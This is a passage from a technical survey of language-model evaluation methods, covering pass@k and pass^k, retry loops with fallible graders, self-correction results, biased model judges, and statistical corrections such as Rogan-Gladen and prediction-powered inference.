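Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is inconsistent. It solves about five-sixths of the questions at least once in four attempts, but only about half in all four. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the two figures for single questions are almost the same. Its 7.6-point gap between the family measures comes mostly from questions it gets wrong every time.

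Kelly and colleagues are too generous in concluding that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of underlying capability. They base this on the models solving nearly every family at least once, but a model can get 100% on the family measure by solving one variant in each family and always failing the other three. In their breakdown, inconsistency between attempts accounts for only about half of the average shortfall in the strictest score. The other half comes from questions that a model failed on all six attempts.

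Coverage can also hide an improvement. When Gemini 4 Carbon used more reasoning effort, its score for succeeding on all 16 attempts rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its score for succeeding on at least one stayed at 100%. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, so these figures don't measure how often the model fails on everyday requests.

### Choosing k

One way to compare these measures is to ask how often a model must solve a problem before it counts. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success probability of at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of this share over all values of τ:

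$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

At $k=1$, all values of τ have equal weight. At $k=256$, half the weight falls on values below 0.27%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model succeeds very rarely or practically never. For pass^k, the weight is $k\tau^{k-1}$, and at $k=4$ half of it falls on values above 84%.

The choice of $k$ should therefore follow from the claim.

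| Claim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| This proof is correct | A check of the proof, for any $k$ |
| A user who asks once will get the right answer | pass@1 |
| A programmer with good tests will get working code within ten drafts | pass@10 |
| A misuser is unlikely to succeed | pass@k, with $k$ at least as large as the misuser's budget |
| An agent will complete the same nightly task all week | pass^7 |
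| Training has widened the range of problems a model can solve | pass@k from $k=1$ to a large $k$, with checks for lucky answers |

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting results at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts, because pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) and coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) can move in opposite directions. Scores from many attempts are less useful when the answers are easy to guess. Random guessing passes 58% of four-option questions within three attempts, but it would solve almost no programming problems with thorough tests, even in a thousand attempts.

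## What happens when a fallible grader picks among attempts?

Pass@k gives credit if any of $k$ attempts is correct, but a user usually needs one answer, so developers often pair a model with a grader, also called a verifier, that picks one. The usual measure of such a pair is best-of-n accuracy. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses a version in which the verifier scores every candidate answer and only the highest-scoring one is marked right or wrong.

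Best-of-n accuracy can be far below pass@k. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the two on 128 competition mathematics problems. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k reached 98%, but the accuracy of a majority vote over the same attempts stayed near 43%.

### The retry loop

In the simplest arrangement, the model tries a question until the grader accepts a response or $k$ attempts run out, and the evaluator reports the share of questions that ended in an acceptance. By the same formula as for an observed score, the grader accepts any one attempt with probability

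$$a = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

The grader rejects all $k$ attempts with probability $(1-a)^k$, so the reported score is

$$\text{reported} = 1-(1-a)^k$$

Only a fraction $p \times \text{TPR}/a$ of the accepted responses are correct, whichever attempt they come from. The share of questions that end with a correct answer is therefore

$$\text{correct} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^k\right]$$

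Suppose the model has a success probability of 0.3 on every question, and the grader has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%. Then $a$ is 0.425.

| Attempts allowed | Reported score | Accepted answer is correct | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 28.5% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 66.9% | 44.9% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 81.0% | 54.3% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 62.8% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 66.8% | 97.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 67.1% | 100% |

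With five attempts, the evaluator reports 94% for a system that gives the right answer 63% of the time. More attempts push the reported score towards 100%, but the true success rate never exceeds 67%. The loop is still useful, because a single attempt without it is right only 30% of the time.

Iyengar proved a more general version of this result, which also covers a system that makes all its attempts and then randomly picks one the grader accepted to submit. Both systems are equally accurate, but the one that stops at the first acceptance makes fewer attempts on average.

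The ceiling follows from the odds that a response is correct. Before grading, these odds are $p/(1-p)$, and an acceptance multiplies them by TPR/FPR. Here they rise from 3:7 to about 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. With the same grader, a model with a success probability of 0.05 could never do better than 20%. To raise the ceiling in the table to 95%, the grader would need an FPR of about 2%. If the FPR is higher than the TPR, accepted answers are less likely to be correct than attempts chosen at random.

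A low TPR does the most damage when there are few attempts. With one attempt, the grader in the table can only reject answers, so the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 28.5%. The loss can be much larger in practice. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that rejecting any patch a model judge rated below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had one attempt. With more attempts, if the judge rejects a correct patch, the agent can produce another.

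A question the model never solves also contributes to the reported score. Its success probability is zero, so $a$ equals the FPR, and the chance that the grader accepts at least one of five attempts is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. That figure assumes that the wrong answers vary and that the grader might accept any of them. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time and the grader always judges it the same way, more attempts don't raise the chance of acceptance.

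### The hard questions come last

A benchmark normally mixes easy and hard questions, which widens the gap between the reported score and the true one. For example, a model with a success probability of 0.6 on half the questions and zero on the rest has the same pass@1 of 30%. With the same grader and five attempts, the evaluator reports 83%, while 44% of the answers are correct.

Most easy questions get an accepted answer early, so later acceptances come mainly from questions the model can't solve. In this example, 67% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are correct, but only 9% of those accepted on the fifth. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern for mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic check, they found more wrong ones among problems that had needed more attempts. Model judges underestimated how many were wrong.

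Programming benchmarks are convenient for measuring this effect because researchers can use the original tests as the fallible grader and a more thorough set as the truth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan did this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) for two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. In one HumanEval task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the more thorough ones.

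A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. For some models, the share was so large that even unlimited attempts would not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The reason is the same ceiling as in the retry loop. The model in the table can reach at most 67%, so it can never match a model that is right 70% of the time on its first try.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a faulty program does harm. They gave one point for a correct program, took away up to eight for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four Llama and Code Llama models they tested, even though making more attempts lost no points. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

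A finite limit like this depends on the questions differing in difficulty. If every question were equally hard, the same share of acceptances would be wrong at every attempt, so retrying would either always be worthwhile or never be. In the example with easy and hard questions, a penalty of one point makes two attempts the best limit, because most of the answers accepted on the third attempt are wrong. The best limit also varied between models. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts, so the best limit was much higher at low penalties. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

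Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This looks like the opposite of Stroebl and colleagues' finding, though Iyengar presents it as a replication. The two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Iyengar's is the FPR, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues' is the share of passing programs that are wrong.

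Both results can be true if the strong model's mistakes are harder to catch but it makes far fewer of them. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, about 15% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

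### Oracle selection

A grader that applies a sound answer key has an FPR of zero, which removes the ceiling. If it also accepts every correct answer, the loop's score is pass@k, which accurately measures how many questions the model got right at least once. But the score doesn't describe what a user without the key would get. This problem is separate from grader error, and one evaluation can have both, as the MIT cascade probably did.

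Oracle selection also produced some of the early evidence that language models can correct themselves. In 2023, Kim et al. and Shinn et al. reported large gains from having a model review and revise its answers, but both used the true answers to decide when to stop. The next table gives the scores from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which allowed up to two rounds of revision, with and without the true answers.

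| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The largest gain with the answer key was on CommonSenseQA, but random guessing could produce most of it. Each question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, two different random guesses among the other four would succeed half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, 1.8 points below what it scored by reviewing and revising its answers.

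Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave models even more help. They showed each of eight small models its faulty reasoning on questions it had got wrong, along with the correct answers, and had it write itself hints that didn't give the answers away. When the models retried the questions with their hints, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average. Even this may overstate the value of the hints, because the models retried only questions they had got wrong, so a second attempt without a hint could also have raised accuracy but not lowered it.

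Without a key, a system has to risk replacing right answers. Suppose that a detector flags $N$ answers as suspicious and a fraction $\pi$ of them really are wrong. If retrying repairs a fraction $R$ of the wrong ones and breaks a fraction $D$ of the right ones, the number of correct answers changes by

$$N\left[\pi R-(1-\pi)D\right]$$

Retrying the answers that a fairly accurate error detector flags can still lower accuracy. If 70 of 100 flagged answers are wrong, and retrying fixes 20% of those but breaks 60% of the 30 right ones, the system gains 14 right answers and loses 18. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses this trade-off and reports tests of several retry policies on 1,319 questions. The best policy raised accuracy from 27.82% to 28.96%, a difference that could be due to chance.

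### Checkers that a user can run

Some tasks have a reliable check that doesn't need the answer key. In the Game of 24, for example, a player has to combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can check a proposed combination by calculating it. A system that retries until it passes this check uses only information that a user also has, so its score fairly describes what the user would get.

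Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared this kind of check with self-critique. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four types: the Game of 24, colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match, planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), and the same planning problems with the names disguised (Mystery Blocksworld). In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 proposed a solution and a separate call to GPT-4 judged it. If that call rejected the solution, GPT-4 tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

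In other versions, the team replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a sound checker, a program that is always right about whether a solution works. Its feedback to GPT-4 either marked the solution wrong or identified the first error. In the simplest version, the team gave GPT-4 no feedback and repeated the original prompt until the checker accepted a solution or the attempts ran out.

| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Checker, "wrong" only | Checker, first error | Resampling with checker, 15 tries | Resampling with checker, 25 tries |
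|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks, while every version with the sound checker raised it. Plain resampling kept most of the gain, which suggests that much of it came from making extra guesses and reliably recognising a good one. Taking the most frequent of 15 answers, with no checker, left all four scores within 2 points of the score for a single answer. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) had found that plans were worse with self-critique than with a sound checker, and attributed this to the model's poor judging.

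Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback makes very little difference. That fits three of the tasks, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above plain resampling. Feedback can evidently help when the model can act on it.

GPT-4's error rates as a judge explain some of the failures. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, a TPR of about 4%, and accepted 6.5% of the incorrect ones. If the same rates applied inside the loop, its approval would make a colouring slightly less likely to be correct. On Mystery Blocksworld its FPR was only 0.5%, so its approval made a plan more likely to be correct, but it rejected 97% of the correct plans and the loop usually ran out of rounds.

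Self-critique helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 also judged most evenly, with a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 19%. If every attempt had a 0.4 chance of success on every problem, those rates would cap the retry loop's score at 75%. The actual score was 55%, perhaps because some problems were much harder than others and because each new attempt came with a longer history of failures. These results are for a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may judge much better.

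### Asking more judges, or asking again

Taking a majority vote over several unreliable verdicts raises the retry loop's ceiling only if it increases the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. Iyengar tested this with eight model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, taking either one verdict per answer or the majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random.

On MATH-500, taking a majority vote over nine verdicts raised the TPR from 93.1% to 95.5% and the FPR from 50.7% to 53.4%, but the accuracy of the selected answers hardly changed. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting makes such answers more likely to pass. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, fewer wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges. Voting cut the FPR by a quarter and, with 64 attempts to choose from, raised accuracy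 by 4.8 points.

Buvanesh and colleagues studied what happens when a model repeatedly judges its own answers. They tested Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on contest mathematics from HMMT, programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and puzzles from Reasoning Gym. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and scored each answer several times on a scale from 1 to 10. The answer with the highest average score became the final answer.

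To find out why the models picked wrong answers, the team looked at every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The model misranks a pair if it gives the incorrect answer a score at least as high as the correct one's. If $m$ is the probability of misranking a pair, then

$$m = m^2 + m(1-m)$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaged over all pairs, they add up to the expected ranking error, which is the share of pairs the model misranks. A pair it always misranks has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. A pair it ranks by coin toss has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25.

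Averaging the scores from repeated evaluations affects these pairs differently. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs, the correct answer tends to get the higher score, but a single evaluation misranks the pair 30% of the time. In the tenth, the incorrect answer tends to score higher, and a single evaluation misranks the pair 70% of the time. The ranking error is then 0.34, made up of 0.13 squared bias and 0.21 variance. After a very large number of evaluations, the model ranks the nine pairs correctly every time and the tenth wrongly every time. The error falls to 0.10, all of it squared bias.

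Buvanesh and colleagues found this pattern in both models on all three benchmarks. Between the 10th and 20th rounds of scoring, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. By then, bias accounted for 66% to 87% of the ranking error. They estimate that it would account for 91% to 99% with much more computing.

For example, one HMMT question asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The answer is 1/576, but many of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and arrived at 576. Of its 128 answers, 45 were right and 67 were 576, so a majority vote would also have failed. When the model scored one of the wrong solutions in isolation 20 times, it gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of them.

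Comparing answers helped the model score them. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, the solution got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 evaluations. In one group, the model compared the answers 576 and 1/576 and worked out that the numbers didn't have to be greater than 1. Buvanesh and colleagues turned this into a general method called SCORPIO, which repeatedly shuffles the answers into groups of four and averages each answer's scores. On mathematics and puzzles, its best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the strongest earlier method's among those they tested.

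Even so, the accuracy of the selected answers levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128 across the six combinations of model and benchmark. Some of the gap on HMMT may come from lucky answers, which pass@128 counts but a careful judge might reject. Generating more answers did not close the gap. With an earlier selection method, GPT-OSS-20B's gap on LiveCodeBench grew from about 5 points with 8 answers to about 11 with 128.

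Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, also levelled off about 9 points below pass@8 when choosing among eight of its own attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. This gap is smaller than the one between pass@5 and pass@1 for Claude Fable 5.1 on version 4, though the tasks and numbers of attempts differ.

Using a different judge can reduce the bias. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's answers, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. This is only weak evidence of self-preference in Qwen3.5-4B, because GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model. Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, had about the same bias as Qwen on LiveCodeBench, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs, so their errors partly differed and combining their scores might help.

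### When a best-of-n score is legitimate

A developer can fairly report a best-of-n score if the system picks its answer without seeing the answer key and a user could run the same system. The score is then the pass@1 of a larger system: the model and grader together, run with a set number of attempts. A company that sells a model with a built-in selection step should test the two together, since that is what its customers will use. But it shouldn't present the result as the score of the model alone.

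The selector and the final grader must use different information. A programming system may choose among its drafts using tests that come with the problem or tests it has written itself, as long as the chosen program is scored on a separate set of hidden tests. If the same tests were used for both selection and grading, every selected program would pass, and the result would be an ordinary pass@k. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the faulty programs in their study if they had used the original tests for both.

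Choosing settings can also leak information from the answer key. An evaluator who tries several values of $n$ or several acceptance thresholds and reports the best one has used the answers to choose it. Iyengar avoided this by choosing the settings on half of each benchmark's questions and measuring the result on the other half. The chosen settings scored within 0.8 points of the best ones in hindsight. Which selector works better also depends on the benchmark. Picking the answer with the highest combined score from many weak graders gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, against about 81% with the model judges, but on GPQA it did worse than a single judge's verdict.

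The developer should also disclose the cost, including the cost of judging. In SCORPIO, scoring $n$ answers in groups of $g$ for $r$ rounds takes $rn/g$ calls to the judge, so

$$\text{cost} = n \times \text{cost per answer} + \frac{rn}{g} \times \text{cost per judging call}$$

Scoring 128 answers in groups of four over 20 rounds takes 640 judging calls on top of the 128 attempts. The final accuracy alone doesn't show whether a method using fewer calls would have done as well.

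A fair comparison gives every method the same number of responses per question. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tested a method in which several copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to school mathematics problems. The debate scored 83.0% using nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

The first attempt also needs a clear prompt. An earlier study reported that revision raised GPT-3.5's score from 44.0% to 67.0% on a task that required it to use every word from a list, but the original prompt hadn't clearly asked for every word. With a clearer prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

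## Can human labels correct a biased judge?

An evaluator without an answer key can often pay experts to grade a few hundred responses. The evaluator can use these grades, or human labels, to see how often the judge is wrong and to correct its score on the thousands of responses that no person has graded. The correction can only be as good as the experts' grading, so if they accept a faulty proof, the corrected score will count it as right too.

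### Working back from the judge's score

A judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30% gives a score of 56% to a model that is right 40% of the time. Anyone who knows the two rates can recover the 40% by solving the observed-score formula for $p$:

$$p = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.56 - 0.30}{0.95 - 0.30} = \frac{0.26}{0.65} = 0.40$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges and explains how to calculate its margin of error.

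The margin can be wide because the evaluator has to estimate the two rates. Suppose the judge alone grades 2,000 responses, and both the judge and experts grade a random sample of 200 more. The experts find 80 of the 200 right and 120 wrong. The judge accepts 76 of the 80 and 36 of the 120, which gives the rates above. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0} + \frac{p^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}\right]$$

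where $N$ is the number of responses that only the judge graded, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of wrong and right responses in the labelled sample. The three terms in the brackets are 0.000123, 0.000630 and 0.000095. Dividing their sum by $0.65^2$ gives a variance of 0.0020, so the 95% margin of error is 8.8 points either way. Most of that comes from the uncertain FPR. Having the judge grade another million responses would only reduce the margin to 8.1 points.

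The experts' 200 verdicts alone give an estimate of 40% for the model's accuracy, with a margin of 6.8 points, so in this example the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the labels directly. If the judge can grade an unlimited number of responses and is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, their condition requires that accuracy to be at least 85% when the model is right half the time, and 93% when the model is right 90% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

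The correction becomes unreliable as the TPR and FPR approach each other, because it divides by the difference between them. If the judge in the example had an FPR of 85%, its raw score would be 89% and the margin of error on the corrected score would be about 45 points either way. If the two rates were equal, the judge would give every model the same score, and the true scores could not be recovered. With a small labelled sample, the estimated FPR can exceed the estimated TPR by chance, in which case a higher raw score produces a lower corrected score.

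Some real judges come close to this. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty school programs. The models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 75%, a one-point error in the judge's score would move the corrected score by almost five points.

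### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of the two rates. With the same 2,200 responses, it works as follows:

1. The judge grades the 2,000 unlabelled responses and accepts 56% of them.
2. For each of the 200 labelled responses, the evaluator subtracts the judge's grade (1 or 0) from the expert's. The difference is −1 for the 36 wrong responses that the judge accepted, +1 for the 4 right ones that it rejected, and 0 for the other 160. The average is −32/200, or −0.16.
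3. The evaluator adds this average to the judge's score, which gives 0.56 − 0.16, or 0.40.

In symbols, if $h$ is the human grade and $j$ the judge's grade,

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (h - j)$$

The two averages come from separate responses, so their variances add. The first variance is $0.56 \times 0.44/2000$, or 0.000123. The differences in step 2 have a variance of $40/200 - 0.16^2$, or 0.1744, and dividing by 200 gives 0.000872. The total is 0.000995, which gives a margin of 6.2 points.

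PPI does better than the human labels alone here because the gap between the two grades varies less from response to response (0.174) than the human grade itself (0.24). With a poor judge, the gap can vary more than the human grade, and PPI then does worse than the labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{h}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar{j}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{j}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

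A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is 0.58. With the best weight, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human grades and the judge's. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.41 and the margin is 5.4 points, about what 320 human labels would give. If the judge's grades were pure noise, the best weight would be zero and the evaluator would be left with the 200 labels.

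| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 56% | ±2.2 | Judge errors that cancel out |
| Human labels alone | 40% | ±6.8 | A random labelled sample |
| Rogan-Gladen | 40% | ±8.8 | The same TPR and FPR on labelled and unlabelled responses |
| PPI | 40% | ±6.2 | The same average judge error on both |
| PPI++ | 40% | ±5.4 | A random labelled sample |

The judge's raw score has the smallest margin and is the only one that is wrong.

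Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. For pass/fail grades, PPI++ is as precise as any method of this kind can be. They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair) as labels. The average 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. But by the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes alone give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision. Both judges predicted the votes poorly, with a TPR only 14 to 46 points above the FPR.

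### Labels from a different test

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen, despite its wide margins, because it can work with labels from another set of responses. Suppose the evaluator's labels come from an easier test on which the model is right 70% of the time. With the same TPR and FPR, the judge would accept 75.5% of those responses, which is only 5.5 points too high. PPI would subtract those 5.5 points from the 56% and give 50.5%, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 40%.

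That advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on both tests, which is doubtful when one test is harder, because judges miss more mistakes on questions they can't solve. If the FPR on the easier test were 10%, Rogan-Gladen would turn the 56% into 54%, which is worse than PPI's estimate in the previous case. Drawing the labelled responses at random from the set that needs a score is safer.

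Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, says that PPI requires random sampling. An evaluator who labels only the responses that are easiest to grade, or only those that look suspicious, will measure an average error that doesn't apply to the rest. With very few human labels, PPI can do worse than those labels alone, and Arawjo's software doesn't apply it with fewer than 15. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, where each human label counts as about 1.5 labels, and is too poor to use if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2.

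### A separate correction for each model

Comparing two models is harder, because a judge may be more lenient with one of them. Models C and D from the discussion of self-preference were right 50% and 55% of the time, but the judge accepted 30% of C's wrong answers and only 10% of D's, so C scored 62.5% and D 56.8%. If the evaluator estimates the error rates from C's responses and applies them to both models, C's corrected score is 50%, as it should be, but D's is

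$$\frac{0.568 - 0.30}{0.65} = 0.41$$

The correction has widened C's false lead from 6 points to 9. With D's own rates, the same formula gives 55%.

The same thing happened in a test reported in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma scored 4.8 points higher by the answer key. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a TPR only 9 points above its FPR, compared with 38 points for Qwen's.

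| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared rates, the correction made the wrong answer more extreme, and its interval was far from the true value. With separate rates, the interval was no longer misleadingly narrow, but it was too wide to use. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, and it made the lead three times too large. It may have overestimated the lead because it relies mainly on the labelled questions when a judge is this poor, and Gemma may have done unusually well on them.

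Fiedler recommends reporting TPR minus FPR for each model, along with the difference between the models. A large difference suggests that shared rates are unsafe, but they can also mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models performed almost equally, and the check showed no clear difference in how well Mistral Large graded the two. Rogan-Gladen with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

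Correcting each model's score separately means paying for labels on every new model's responses. Correcting for a new judge costs less, because it can grade responses that people have already labelled. The evaluator should have the judge regrade those responses even if only its prompt has changed. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the answers fixed and varied only the worked examples shown to the judge. When the examples contained more acceptances than rejections, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. Examples skewed equally towards rejections had no such effect.

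A judge that agrees closely with people on a sample can still produce false findings, though many researchers skip the correction in that case. With thousands of responses, even a small difference in how the judge treats two equally good models can look statistically significant. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, for several standard measures of agreement, false findings were most common at values between 0.80 and 0.90, a level usually called almost perfect.

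Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) explain in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of responses can still overstate one model's score by 5 points and understate another's by 5. Its raw scores are therefore certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores are more than 10 points apart, and the leading models usually differ by much less.

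### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many responses the judge grades. Estimating a score near 50% to within 2 points takes about 2,400 human labels without a judge, so an evaluator using such a judge would need at least about 1,200.

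Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. The most useful judge with this accuracy rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Everything it accepts is correct, but a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong, so the evaluator still needs people to find out how many rejected answers are wrong. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

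The proof has two parts. In the first, Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can beat PPI with the best weight. With unlimited grades from the judge, the value of each human label is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The second part shows that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. Let $r$ be the chance that a response is correct once we know the judge's grade. The variation in correctness that the judge's grade leaves unexplained is the average of $r(1-r)$, out of a total of $p(1-p)$, so

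$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{\text{average of } r(1-r)}{p(1-p)}$$

If the judge makes at least as many grading errors as the model makes mistakes, some algebra shows that the average of $r(1-r)$ is at least $(1-p)/2$. Therefore

$$1-\rho^2 \ge \frac{(1-p)/2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2p} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

and each label is worth at most 2.

The theorem assumes pass/fail grades, a random labelled sample, and a method that uses only the grades, not the content of the questions and responses. "No more accurate" means the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. This is a natural comparison when grading an answer is about as hard as producing it. When grading is much easier, the judge can be more accurate than the model, and the limit rises. For example, if the judge makes half as many errors as the model, a label can be worth up to 4.

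An accurate judge doesn't always greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. In the example with 2,200 responses, the judge grades about 80% of the responses correctly and the model answers only 40% correctly, so the theorem doesn't apply. Even with unlimited grades from that judge, each human label would be worth only 1.7 labels used without the judge.

A judge can even agree with human labels most of the time without providing useful information. If a model is right 95% of the time and the judge accepts a random 95% of its responses, the judge's grades match the correct labels 90.5% of the time and its average score is exactly right. But its grades contain no information about which responses are correct, and the evaluator can't know that the average is right without labelling enough responses to estimate the score directly.

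The savings that Dorner and colleagues calculated from real data were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, the value of a label stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. They note that the gain in earlier studies of PPI for model evaluation was rarely more than 50%.

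A judge can give more information by reporting its confidence. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability for each answer instead of a pass or fail, each human label was worth more for every model tested. The value of a label was slightly above 2 for the weaker Llama 3 70B, but stayed below 2 for models as good as the judge or better. Correcting each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately also rarely raised the value above 2. With Claude judging the slightly weaker GPT-4, labels were worth more than 2 in only six subjects.

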